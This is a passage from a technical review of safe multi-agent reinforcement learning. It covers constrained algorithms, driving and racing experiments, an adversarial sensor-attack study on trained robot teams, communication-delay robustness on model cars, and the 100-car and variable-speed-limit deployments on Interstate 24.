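With five seeds per task, MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and broke the limits no more often than either. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but had more violations on the other two robots. MACPO did worst overall. It had fewer violations than the others early in training but did not learn to avoid them all, even on HalfCheetah. On Ant, MADAC earned about as much reward as HASAC, an unconstrained algorithm, with far fewer violations.

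Some of this advantage may come from the underlying learner. MADAC builds on HASAC, which reuses stored data, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian learn only from fresh data. This could help MADAC because the comparison is by number of samples. On Ant, MADAC also earned substantially more reward than the unconstrained HAPPO, which also learns from fresh data. In addition, Gu and colleagues had tuned MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian for limits on average cost, on a different set of tasks.

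### Learned goals and fixed rules on the road

Drivers on a public road have different destinations and have not trained together. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) that learning from rewards cannot make a car safe in this setting.

Their argument concerns rare events. Suppose a manoeuvre earns between −1 and 1 if it goes well, and ends in an accident with probability $p$. If $p$ is one in a million, a penalty of 100,000 lowers the average reward by only 0.1, which is too little to deter reckless driving. The penalty therefore has to be much larger than $1/p$. A penalty of 10 million lowers the average by 10, but it also raises the variance of the reward to about $p r^2 = 10^{-6} \times 10^{14} = 10^8$, a standard deviation of 10,000. Estimating the average reward of a single policy to within about 1 would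 then take some 100 million trips. The gradient used in training becomes just as noisy.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore split the driving policy in two. A learned part, the "policy for desires", proposes manoeuvres for comfortable driving, such as overtaking a lorry. A planner that does not learn then looks for a trajectory that satisfies hard safety constraints, and the car overtakes only if the planner finds one. Safety filters later used a similar division.

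They also objected to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the car's own action, because other drivers react unpredictably. They showed that policy gradients, a standard family of learning methods, do not need this assumption. To reduce the noise further, they broke long manoeuvres into a hierarchy of smaller decisions and demonstrated the approach on a double merge.

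Hard-coded constraints do not remove the problem at the bridge, because the planner still has to assume something about what the other driver will do. If it assumes that the other car may always go, it waits forever, and if it assumes that the other car will give way, it may cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a car has to allow for unexpected behaviour without driving so defensively that it disrupts traffic.

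### Team racing with tenth-scale cars

In *Dynamic Multi-Team Racing*, Werner, Seyde and colleagues (2023) tested agents with opposed goals on real machines. Two teams of two one-tenth-scale model cars raced each other on an indoor track. A team's result was the position of its better car, so one car could sacrifice its own race to help its teammate.

The researchers trained the driving policies in simulation against earlier versions of themselves and simple scripted drivers, then used them to drive the physical cars without further training. A high-level policy chose a target position on the track every two seconds, and a low-level policy turned it into steering and speed commands 20 times per second. A motion-capture system tracked the cars, and a base station sent them the commands.

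This system gave collisions a small penalty but did not constrain them. The high-level policy, which decided the strategy, had no collision penalty and earned 0.4 whenever its team was in the lead. The low-level policy lost 0.005 for each step in contact, or somewhat more for hitting another car from behind. It lost at least 0.625 for cutting a corner, which is 125 times the basic contact penalty. The researchers fitted the cars with plastic covers and bumper bars to limit the damage.

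The tests consisted of 20 five-lap races against each of two kinds of opponent, at a maximum speed of 3.5 m/s. Each race lasted about 40 seconds. One opposing team used a conventional planner that predicted the other cars' movements and tried to avoid collisions. The cars in the other team had learned their strategy individually instead of together.

| Opponents | Learned team's wins, starting in front | Learned team's wins, starting behind | Collisions per car per race, learned team | Collisions per car per race, opponents |
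|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planners | 92% | 63% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Individual learners | 100% | 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The learned team won most races but recorded four times as many collisions as the planners. A collision between opponents involves both teams, so the difference must come from collisions between teammates or from how the researchers assigned collisions to teams. The researchers report that teammates sometimes jostled for position.

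The cars learned to use contact to their advantage by pushing an opponent out of the way from behind, a move known in motor racing as a pit manoeuvre. The rear car also learned to block opponents while its teammate pulled away. With rewards like these, a collision that wins a place is worthwhile. The races are good evidence that competitive behaviour can carry over to real cars, but they did not test a safety constraint.

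### Whether competition can teach safety

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that robots learn to share space safely by interacting with others rather than through isolated safety constraints. Its racing drones trained in a league of varied opponents. In real races at more than 22 m/s, they beat a champion-level human pilot and collided half as often as drones trained with leading single-agent methods.

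This comparison shows that drones learn to avoid others better when they train with others. It does not show that constraints are unnecessary, since policies trained alone had no opponents to avoid. Halving the collision rate also does not guarantee that it stays below a set limit. A drone that crashes in a race usually loses its chance of winning, so the racers' interests partly coincide. The model cars, with their bumpers and small penalties, had much less reason to avoid contact.

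League training may help with the problem at the bridge, however. A car that has trained with some partners that go first and others that wait can't rely on a single partner's convention, so it has to watch what the other car does. Training against varied artificial opponents also made the drones' races with humans safer, although the drones had not trained with people.

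## Noisy or tampered sensors

Most of the policies described so far trained and ran on accurate observations from a simulator or a laboratory's motion-capture system. Ordinary sensors make errors, such as when laser scanners misjudge distances or satellite positions drift, and an attacker may alter their readings. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong investigated whether policies trained under a cost limit stay safe when a few agents receive slightly wrong observations.

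### What the attacker can change

In their threat model, the attack happens after training, when the policies are fixed. The attacker gains access to the sensors of $m$ randomly chosen agents and can shift every number in their observations by at most $\epsilon$ at each step. If the delivery robots measured distances in metres, $\epsilon = 0.06$ would allow every distance to be wrong by up to 6 cm, some too long and others too short. The other agents still observe correctly, and the attacker cannot directly control any agent's actions.

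The attacker knows the state of the whole environment, all the policies, and the critics that estimate future reward and cost. It tries to raise the team's cost without lowering its reward, because an operator might notice a drop in reward. The attack, MinMax, looks for sensor errors that push the affected agents towards high-cost actions even if their teammates do their best to compensate.

MinMax considers the affected agents together because the combined effect of their errors may differ from the sum of the individual effects. At the one-lane bridge, a wrong observation that sends one waiting car across does no harm, but the cars crash if both go. An attacker who looked at one car at a time would miss this.

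The two versions are MinMax-C, which uses the critic for cost, and MinMax-R, which uses the critic for reward. MinMax-R can also make a team less safe, because a policy trained under a cost limit has given up some reward to stay within it. For example, an error that makes the centre of the room look clear may lead a delivery robot to take the faster route again.

### The four algorithms under attack

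The four attacked algorithms included MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and HASAC-Lag. HASAC-Lag adds a penalty on expected cost to HASAC, an unconstrained algorithm that reuses stored data.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the fourth method, WCMASAC. It limits conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes, so its cost critic learns the distribution of costs. When Liu and colleagues applied the limit to the worst 1% of outcomes instead of the worst 99%, both cost and reward fell.

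WCMASAC and a version of HASAC with a limit on expected cost stayed within their cost limits on all six simulated walking and running tasks with speed limits. MACPO exceeded its cost limit on most of the tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian occasionally did so on three, although nobody had tampered with the observations. A policy that guards against its worst outcomes might also cope better with wrong observations.

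### Results with three of six agents affected

The main test used the simulated hand reorientation task described earlier, with six agents controlling the two hands and a cost of 1 for every step in which one finger moved too far. The table shows average cost and reward per episode when three agents received errors of up to 0.06. The random noise added a new error to every number at every step.

| Algorithm | Cost, accurate sensors | Cost, random noise | Cost, MinMax-C | Reward, accurate sensors | Reward, random noise | Reward, MinMax-C |
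|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 | 526.3 | 497.4 | 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 618.7 | 597.4 | 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 632.9 | 609.7 | 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 542.7 | 501.9 | 552.4 |

Under attack, MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost rose from 0.0 to 21.4 while its reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. An operator who monitored only the reward would have seen nothing wrong with any of the four algorithms.

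Random noise did about as much damage to MACPO and HASAC-Lag as the attack, so noisy sensors are a concern for both even when no attack is expected. The noise nearly doubled MACPO's cost. Both algorithms also lost some reward, but the loss was smaller than the reward's standard deviation and would be hard to notice in a few episodes.

Random noise had no effect on MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost and almost none on WCMASAC's. Their policies may keep the finger far enough inside its range that small errors in changing directions do not push it outside. A badly calibrated sensor, which Zhu and colleagues did not try, would be a harder test because its errors are in the same direction at every step and do not cancel.

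WCMASAC's limit on bad outcomes gave it no clear protection against the attack. Its cost rose by 19.1, compared with 21.4 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 19.9 for HASAC-Lag. This is unsurprising, because a policy can only learn to avoid the bad outcomes that occur in training, and these algorithms do not train with tampered observations.

An earlier attack, designed for single agents, caused much of the same harm as the new one. It also pushes towards high predicted cost but ignores how teammates will respond, and it raised MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost to 18.6. The researchers compared each version of MinMax with its simpler counterpart in 24 settings. MinMax produced a higher average cost in all of them, but in seven the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

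### A rise in cost or a broken limit

Zhu and colleagues call an attack effective if it increases the cost at all. They give no cost budget for any of their tasks and say only that their training settings follow the benchmark papers. The results therefore show how much the cost rose, but not whether it exceeded the budget.

Budgets used elsewhere offer a rough comparison. Zhao and colleagues set theirs at 110 on the same hand task, while *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a different benchmark, uses a default of 25 for every constrained algorithm, including MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

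- With a budget of 110, only MACPO would have gone from meeting its limit to breaking it.
- With a budget of 25, only WCMASAC would have done so, and by a small margin. MACPO and HASAC-Lag would have been over the limit before the attack.
- MAPPO-Lagrangian's 21.4 is within both budgets.

The researchers also define the reported costs as totals for the team. If the budget of 25 applies to each agent, the total could reach 150 without any agent exceeding its limit. The attack clearly made all four teams less safe, but the data do not show how many of them it caused to exceed their own safety limits.

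### How much harm the theory allows

The researchers also prove an upper bound on the harm that wrong observations can do. If $m$ agents receive errors of at most $\epsilon$ for one step, the expected discounted cost from state $s$ rises by at most

$$2\,m^2\,\epsilon\,L\,c\left(p(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which any agent's action probabilities change with its observation, and $c$ describes how strongly one agent's action can affect the cost. The term $p(s)$ is the highest probability, over all joint actions, of reaching an unsafe state in the next step.

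The bound grows in proportion to the size of the errors and to the square of the number of affected agents. If three agents are affected instead of one, the bound is nine times as large. The team can be three times as likely to act differently, and the change can be three times as harmful because three agents may be acting wrongly at once.

With $\epsilon = 0.06$, $L = c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p(s) = 0$, the bound is about 12 for one agent and 107 for three. If each step costs the team at most 1, the bound for three agents is uninformative because the cost can never exceed 100. For errors that last the whole episode, a second theorem adds a term for the unfamiliar states the team drifts into. With the same numbers, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by about 15,000, even with one affected agent. Zhu and colleagues give no values of $L$ or $c$ for their trained networks, so nobody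 can calculate the actual bound for the hand task.

An upper bound also does not predict how much an attack will raise cost. When MinMax-C attacked one, two and three agents, WCMASAC's cost rose by 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1, nearly in proportion to the number of agents attacked, while MACPO's rose by 40.4, 60.3 and 63.7. Larger errors did not always do more harm either. With two or three agents affected, the attacks on WCMASAC were strongest at an error size of about 0.06.

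The bound requires an agent's action probabilities to change gradually with its observation. This condition fails for a policy that gives one exact command for each observation, as many trained policies do in operation. Even a tiny change in that command moves all the probability from one action to another, so no finite $L$ exists.

### Whether constraints make teams easier to attack

The researchers argue that safety constraints can become a weakness, because agents that rely on one another to stay within a shared limit behave more predictably, and an attacker can exploit this. When one agent's error brings the team closer to the limit, the others have to act to reduce cost, and MinMax accounts for this response in advance.

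The experiments cannot show whether constraints increase the risk, because all four victims had constraints. A fair test would also attack the same teams trained without a cost limit and compare the increases.

The experiments show some sign of the predicted response. One simulated six cars, each with its own controller, at a junction without traffic lights. The cost rose as the time until two nearby cars would collide got shorter, so it reflected near misses. The attacker affected one car and did the most harm when it assumed that the other cars would compensate to a moderate degree. When costs were high, the other cars' next actions were also closer to those the attacker had predicted.

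In a third environment, six agents controlled the joints of the simulated HalfCheetah robot. Cost rose with the number of affected agents for all four algorithms, and MinMax-R did the most harm. Random noise often sharply reduced reward, which would make the noise easier to detect here than in the hand task.

All three environments were simulated, and the attacker knew the team's policies and critics. An outsider would have to estimate these by watching the team, and the researchers did not test how well this works. MinMax also needed about 0.6 seconds of computing per step in the hand simulator. A robot that receives 20 commands per second would take 12 steps before the first false reading was ready. The tests are therefore more useful as a check on the policies than as a forecast of real attacks. The random noise does not have these knowledge and computing requirements.

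### Monitoring, training and wider margins

Zhu and colleagues suggest two defences but tested neither. The first is to compare the critic's predicted cost with the actual cost and raise an alarm if they differ. This requires a cost measurement that does not come from the affected sensors, because a robot whose sensors overstate the distance to its neighbour by 5 cm will also log too few violations.

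The second defence is to train policies to tolerate wrong observations, which Zhu and colleagues propose to do by extending work on single agents. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), an adversary shows the agent a false state close to the true one, while the environment continues from the true state. For example, a car might hit a wall because its satellite position is slightly off. Training penalizes the policy when a small change in the observation would change its action probabilities a lot. This would reduce $L$ in the bound above, and halving $L$ would halve the one-step bound. According to Zhu and colleagues, this kind of training has made single agents more robust to bounded errors.

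A policy that reacts less to false changes in sensor readings will also react less to real ones. A real change of 6 cm may be a reason to brake when another robot is close.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the agent instead trains against an adversary that learns which errors do the most damage. For safe teams, such an adversary would have to be trained to raise the safety cost. If it were trained only to lower the reward, it would have no reason to find the errors in the hand task, which left the reward intact. It would also have to vary which agents it affects, and a team of six has 41 possible groups of one to three agents. The unaffected agents would need to learn how to respond to teammates that act on false information.

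Teams that use a safety filter can handle sensor errors more simply, by allowing for them in the safety margin, provided the designer knows how large the errors can be. In the earlier example of two robots on a line, the filter keeps their centres at least 0.5 m apart, and they touch at 0.3 m. If each robot's position is wrong by up to 6 cm, the measured distance is wrong by up to 12 cm. The filter then guarantees a true distance of only 0.38 m, which still prevents contact. A designer who wants to guarantee the full 0.5 m can set the limit at 0.62 m.

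The study did not include teams with filters or shields, so their performance under attack is unknown. Decentralised shields may be more fragile than filters because they rely on all agents observing the same safety information. If one agent's sensor is wrong, two shields can act on conflicting information and permit actions that are unsafe together.

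## From simulator to vehicles: tenth-scale cars and a hundred-car highway test

Zhu and colleagues tampered with observations in a simulator, where every reading still arrived on time. On real vehicles, even correct readings arrive late, tyres slip and motors respond slowly. Engineers call the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on the real system the sim-to-real gap. Liu and David (2026) explain in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that simulators often leave out effects that seem minor, such as friction, air resistance and sensor delays.

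A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which trainers vary the simulator's properties so that the policy has to cope with the whole range, rather than building one highly accurate simulator. They can vary the visual scene, such as the lighting, or physical properties, such as mass and friction. Liu and David cite a robotic hand that OpenAI trained in simulation with objects of varying size, mass and friction before transferring the policy to the physical hand.

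Randomisation mainly prepares a policy for the properties its trainers vary. If the delivery robots train on floors with different amounts of grip but always receive each other's positions instantly, they get no practice with radio messages that arrive a fifth of a second late.

### Measuring the delay before training

In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) first measured the radio delay on the real cars. They then built delays into the simulator, trained the policies there and ran them on the cars without further training.

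The cars are one-tenth the size of real ones, and each carries its own laser scanner, camera, motion sensor and computer. They exchange information over Wi-Fi five times per second, and each message takes 10 to 20 ms to arrive. In several of the drone flights and in the model-car races described earlier, a camera system tracked the machines and a central computer calculated their commands.

Training took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each car's policy chooses among keeping its lane, changing lane, speeding up, braking and making an emergency stop. The car observes its own state without delay but receives information from its neighbours late. In one version of the training, every message arrives two time steps late, and in another the delay varies between zero and five steps.

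The reward favours speed and progress, and subtracts points for collisions and for each intervention by the safety filter. Each agent has an additional critic that estimates its expected return if its observations are wrong, a form of the robust training that Zhu and colleagues proposed.

A conventional controller turns the chosen manoeuvre into a driving command. Smith and colleagues tried a simple PID controller, which corrects the current error, and model predictive control. A safety filter then limits the command, both in training and on the cars. Each car runs its own filter, which uses the car's state, a map of fixed obstacles and the latest messages from neighbouring cars. The filter uses wider safety margins because the neighbours may have moved since sending their messages. If no safe command exists, the car makes an emergency stop.

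### Collisions on two miniature tracks

The researchers tested the cars on a three-lane highway and a two-lane oval, each with zero, one or two obstacles. They compared their method with versions that lacked one of its components and with domain randomisation. The table shows collision counts and completion times, presumably in seconds.

| Version | Collisions with 0, 1 and 2 obstacles (same on both tracks) | Time on highway, 2 obstacles | Time on oval, 2 obstacles |
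|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, varying delay, predictive control | 0, 0, 0 | 34.5 | 50.2 |
| Full method, fixed delay, predictive control | 0, 0, 0 | 35.2 | 51.4 |
| Full method, varying delay, PID | 0, 0, 0 | 36.1 | 51.6 |
| Full method, fixed delay, PID | 0, 0, 0 | 36.8 | 52.4 |
| Filter, but no delay in training | 0, 1, 2 | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| No radio | 0, 1, 1 | 39.5 | 57.1 |
| No filter | 1, 2, 3 | 38.0 | 53.1 |
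| Domain randomisation | 2, 3, 5 | 39.2 | 59.0 |

None of the four versions of the full method had a collision. Cars that used the radio but had not trained with delays did no better than cars without a radio, although the counts are too small to show a real difference.

The comparison is weak evidence against domain randomisation. The randomised policies trained with random noise in their observations but without random delays, and they apparently had no safety filter. Varying the delay between zero and five steps is also a form of domain randomisation, applied to the property that Smith and colleagues wanted the policy to handle.

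The zero collision counts are also hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many runs are behind each count or how many cars were on the track. Three runs without a collision, for example, would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 63% per run, at 95% confidence.

The collision counts are identical on the two tracks for every method and number of obstacles, and ten of the counts for each track are above zero. If collisions were independent chance events and the reported counts were their true averages, all ten would match less than once in a million attempts. The cars may have met nearly the same situations on both tracks, or the table may contain an error, but the paper does not comment on the match. Its discussion also says the version without a filter finished some scenarios faster, but the table shows it finishing later than all four versions of the full method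 in every scenario. The exact figures therefore need independent confirmation.

### Why the filter did not prevent every collision

Smith and colleagues also ran 50 test episodes of each version in simulation. They describe the results as averages, but the collision counts are whole numbers, so they are probably totals. All the versions with a filter in this table used predictive control.

| Version | Message delay in steps | Collisions | Average return |
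|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 0 | 120.2 |
| Full method | 2 | 2 | 125.2 |
| Full method | 5 | 1 | 161.9 |
| Full method | varying, 0 to 5 | 0 | 139.7 |
| Domain randomisation | 2 | 10 | 95.1 |
| Filter, but no delay in training | 2 | 15 | 75.7 |
| No filter | 2 | 42 | 28.8 |
| No filter or robust training | 2 | 45 | 25.3 |

With a two-step delay, the version without a filter had 42 collisions and the full method had two. Smith and colleagues claim that the filter guarantees that the cars take only provably safe actions, but a barrier function can guarantee this only under certain conditions, which delayed messages can violate.

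In the earlier example of two robots on a line, the filter allows them to approach each other at up to 1.2 m/s when they are 0.9 m apart. Suppose robot 1 knows its own position exactly, but its last message from robot 2 is 0.2 s old, and robot 2 has been approaching at 0.6 m/s since then. Robot 2 is now 12 cm closer than the position robot 1's filter is using. The true distance is 0.78 m, so the limit should be $3 \times (0.78 - 0.5) = 0.84$ m/s.

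As with sensor errors, the designer can widen the margin, this time by the furthest that a neighbour can travel during the delay:

$$\Delta = v_{\max}\,\tau_{\max} .$$

At a top speed of 0.6 m/s and a maximum delay of 0.2 s, this adds 12 cm to the margin. At 2 m/s it adds 40 cm, twice the original 20 cm margin, and the robots may no longer fit past each other. The margin can be smaller if the filter predicts the neighbour's position from its last known speed, but it must still allow for braking and turning. The guarantee fails whenever a delay exceeds $\tau_{\max}$. Smith and colleagues assume that delays are bounded but do not state the bound or the size of the extra margin, so readers cannot tell whether the simulated delays exceeded the bound.

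The emergency stop may also have caused some collisions. It begins when the filter can no longer find a safe command, and by then the car may be too close to stop in time. Another car may hit it from behind as it stops. The filter also runs only ten times per second, and the car may not follow the filter's commands exactly. The paper does not say which of these led to the collisions.

The two collisions are too few to show that training with a fixed delay is less safe than training with a varying one. A policy that collides in 4% of episodes has a 13% chance of completing 50 episodes without a collision. Returns were highest with a five-step delay, which is surprising because older information should make driving harder and because Smith and colleagues report that longer fixed delays made performance worse during training. Chance differences between training runs may be larger than the effect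 of the delay.

Letting the cars share information by radio reduced the filter's average intervention rate from 18.7% to 11.4%.

### From 20 to 200 milliseconds

Smith and colleagues measured delays of 10 to 20 ms on the model cars, but they say that vehicle networks in real use have delays of 50 to 200 ms because of congestion, handoffs between parts of the network and security checks. At 30 m/s, a normal motorway speed, a car travels 0.3 to 0.6 m in 10 to 20 ms and 1.5 to 6 m in 50 to 200 ms, which can be more than its own length.

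The model cars send a message every 200 ms, and the researchers measured a transmission delay of 10 to 20 ms. The latest information can therefore be 220 ms old just before the next message arrives, or 420 ms old if one message is lost. On these cars, the interval between messages matters more than the transmission delay. With a transmission delay of 200 ms and the same interval, information could be up to 400 ms old, in which time a car at 30 m/s travels 12 m.

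To prepare the policies for longer delays, the researchers also drew training delays from distributions observed in urban vehicle networks. The paper does not give the length of a simulated step. If it matches the 100 ms between decisions on the real cars, the two-step delay is 200 ms and the varying delay reaches 500 ms. In that case the simulations cover the range of delays in a production network, but the cars were tested only on a fast local network.

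### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project, a collaboration between several universities, ran a much larger test on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It put learned controllers on 100 Nissan Rogues and drove them in the morning rush hour. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers built the controller and what they measured.

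The aim was to smooth stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and cars further back may stop completely for no visible reason. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently and absorb part of the wave, which saves fuel for it and the cars behind it.

The researchers trained the controller with PPO, the single-agent method that MAPPO extends to teams, in a simulator with a single lane. The leading car replayed the speed of a real drive on Interstate 24. The learning car drove behind it, followed by 24 simulated human drivers. A standard formula set each simulated driver's acceleration based on their speed, the gap in front and the speed of the car ahead.

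The researchers handled safety through the reward, not through a cost budget. The first reward penalised fuel use and strong acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash to avoid further penalties. Penalising gaps that were too small or too large did not stop the crashes. The crashes ended after the researchers counted the fuel use of all the following cars and lengthened the period over which the learner added up its rewards. The reward for the deployed controller also penalised differences from a target speed.

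### The layers around the controller

On the road, the neural network could change only two settings of the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control: the maximum speed and a following gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The factory system measured the distance to the car in front and controlled the accelerator and brakes. Instead of this distance, the deployed network received a signal showing whether there was a car within about 80 m. This design let the researchers use the controller on nearly 100 cars, only a few of which would have accepted direct acceleration commands.

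After drivers gave feedback on the ride, the researchers also added limits to the speed setting. If $a$ is the speed that the network requests and $\bar v$ is the car's average speed over the last second, both in miles per hour, the setting is

$$s = \min\Big(\max\big(\min(\max(a,\ \bar v - 15),\ \bar v + 5),\ 20\big),\ 73\Big) .$$

If a car has averaged 40 mph and the network requests 65, the setting is 45. If the car is stopped in a queue, the setting is 20 mph, and the car relies on the factory system to avoid hitting the one in front. The limits therefore prevent abrupt changes but do not keep a safe distance by themselves.

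The cars did not communicate with each other. A central server sent each one a target speed based on traffic data that were about three minutes old and covered road segments of 500 to 800 m. Data this old would be useless for avoiding collisions, but the factory system reacted to the car in front, so the target speeds only had to indicate where traffic was slowing down.

Every car also had a human driver, who steered. The consortium trained 170 drivers so that 100 could be on the road at a time. They drove repeated loops of about 7 miles each way, in assigned lanes, usually between 6:30 and 9:30 a.m.

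### What happened during the test week

The researchers tested new versions on a few cars while the main fleet was driving, and fixed faults between days.

| Day | Cars with the learned controller | Faults that the researchers list |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5, while more than 80 used the factory cruise control | Delayed response to settings, target speeds stuck at default values, unreliable detection of driving direction, a setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
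| Tuesday | 8, while the main fleet stayed off the road because of the weather | None |
| Wednesday | More than 80, plus 10 with an experimental version | Some eastbound positions classed as westbound, server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80, plus 10 with an experimental version | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 | None |

All 100 cars ran the learned controller together on only one morning. The faults came from the software around the neural network, and the training simulator did not include that software. Even a policy that works as intended can receive the wrong direction of travel or a target speed that has stopped updating.

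Along 4.2 miles of the highway, 276 cameras recorded the traffic. The researchers could not know how traffic would have flowed without their cars, and it varied too much from day to day for a simple comparison between days. They therefore compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car.

Vehicles close behind a controlled car had less variable speeds and used less fuel per second than those further back. Among slower vehicles in a sample from Friday, the determinant of the covariance matrix of speed and acceleration, a measure of their joint spread, was 10.23 up to 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.40 from 300 to 600 m behind. The area over which the points typically scatter is proportional to the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16% smaller for the closer group.

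This pattern is consistent with smoother traffic, but it has other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind the controlled cars also drove more slowly on average, and slower vehicles tend to burn less fuel per second even if they use as much per mile. The controlled cars may also have been in parts of the traffic that were already different. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The project's web page, Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, makes the stronger claim that the experiment demonstrated that about 5% of vehicles can smooth stop-and-go waves. The fuel saving of about 9% that the researchers report for this controller comes from a simulation in which 4% of the vehicles were automated.

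The results also provide little evidence about collisions, because Jang and colleagues report speeds, accelerations and fuel use but no count of crashes or near misses. Even a test without crashes would be weak evidence of safety. If each of the 100 cars had driven 60 miles on Friday, the fleet would have covered 6,000 miles. A controller that caused an average of one crash every 100,000 miles would have a 94% chance of driving that far without one.

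### One hundred copies of a policy trained alone

Jang and colleagues trained a single learner and installed the same controller on every car, so the fleet was multi-agent on the road but not in training. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a companion paper on the Interstate 24 controller, describes traffic as inherently multi-agent but the controller as single-agent.

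A method can be multi-agent even when all its agents share one network. SS-MARL's agents also share a network, but they encounter each other during training and learn how to respond. In the CIRCLES simulator, the learning car encountered only a lead car that replayed recorded driving and cars controlled by a formula for human drivers. After training, the researchers did evaluate eight copies of the controller in one line of traffic, with 24 simulated human drivers between them.

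At such low densities, the copies affect each other only through many human-driven cars, so single-agent training may be a reasonable simplification. If half the cars used the controller, many would follow another copy, which might leave larger gaps and slow down earlier than a human would. Neither the training nor the highway test covered that situation. Frequent lane changes into the larger gaps could also become a problem, although the researchers tested the controller with a lane-change model based on recorded data.

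The same team had earlier used multi-agent training to develop a controller in a simulation of a California motorway. When 10% of the simulated vehicles ran it, average fuel consumption across all vehicles fell by 25%. The team developed this controller before choosing Interstate 24 for the test, and the fleet used a different one.

The highway test therefore supports the claim that a learned policy can run on 100 cars among human drivers if it only adjusts their cruise control and the factory system remains responsible for the distance to the car in front. It provides no evidence that agents trained together keep each other safe on a road, or that any of the constraints described earlier would hold there.

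### Speed signs trained as a team

The same highway does have a system trained with a multi-agent method, but the agents are speed-limit signs. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned policy that has controlled 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 since 8 March 2024.

The researchers trained eight agents with MAPPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch, and all the signs now use the resulting network. Every 30 seconds, each sign chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph based on nearby traffic speeds, how densely vehicles occupy the road, and the limit that the next sign downstream has chosen. The reward encourages the signs to slow drivers in stages before they reach a queue.

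Rewards alone did not guarantee this, so the designers added a hard rule that a sign may not show a limit more than 10 mph above that of the next sign downstream. The signs choose in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, and the software removes any option that would break the rule. If one sign shows 30, the next sign upstream can choose only 30 or 40. Like a shield, this method works because each agent has only a few possible actions to check.

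Further rules then keep the limits close to the actual speed of traffic, apply the legal maximum for each stretch of road and remove a high limit that appears between two lower ones. The traffic centre's software checks the limits again before they appear on the signs.

Between 8 March and 24 April 2024, the system made about 8.9 million decisions. The later rules left 81.3% of westbound decisions and 87.3% of eastbound decisions unchanged. Ten signs have lower legal maximums, which trigger constant corrections in free-flowing traffic. Without those signs, the shares rise to 98.4% and 97.5%, but in the busiest hours they are only 93.1% and 86.6%. These figures count a decision as the policy's own even if the software had already removed some of the policy's options, so they do not show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule.

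Zhang and colleagues also found that sensor readings differed more between the highway and the simulator than between days on the highway or between simulation runs. They conclude that the policy is robust to this mismatch because the later rules rarely changed its decisions. But a speed limit can satisfy every rule and still be a poor choice for the traffic.

The researchers had not yet analysed whether the new limits reduced crashes. Any effect would be indirect, because drivers can ignore the signs. In the training simulations, they assumed that only 5% of drivers would comply.

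## The cases compared: what was tested and what was not

Among the systems described so far, only the cars and the speed-limit signs on Interstate 24 ran outside a laboratory. The table compares them with the other cases. Its last column gives the number of flights, races or drives with physical machines.

| Case | What counts as a violation | When safety is claimed | What designers must know in advance | Largest team in simulation | Largest real team | Real runs |
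|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost methods (MACPO and successors) | Average cost above a budget | After training; in theory also after every update | Cost function and budget | 96 (SS-MARL) | Wheeled vehicles (SS-MARL) | Feasibility check |
| Shields | Any step that breaks a logical rule | Training and operation | The rule and a model of the environment | 9 | None | 0 |
| Filter removed after training (Gadipudi and colleagues) | Collision | Training with the filter, operation without it | Equations of motion | 20 | 5 drones | 18 |
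| Filter for one neighbour at a time (Choi and colleagues) | Too little separation | Operation | Equations of motion | 16 | 3 drones | 2 |
| Learned barrier function (GCBF+) | Collision | Operation | Equations of motion and a nominal controller | 1,024 | 8 drones | Demonstrations |
| Epigraph form (Def-MARL) | Any unsafe state | Operation | A simulator | 512 | 7 drones | 41 |
| Generalised Nash equilibrium (MADAC) | Any step beyond a limit on speed or posture | After training | A simulator | 4 | None | 0 |
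| Team racing (Werner and colleagues) | None; contact has a small penalty | Not claimed | A simulator | 4 | 4 cars | 40 |
| Tampered sensors (*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) | Rise in total cost per episode | Not claimed; a test of trained policies | The attacker knows policies and critics | 6 | None | 0 |
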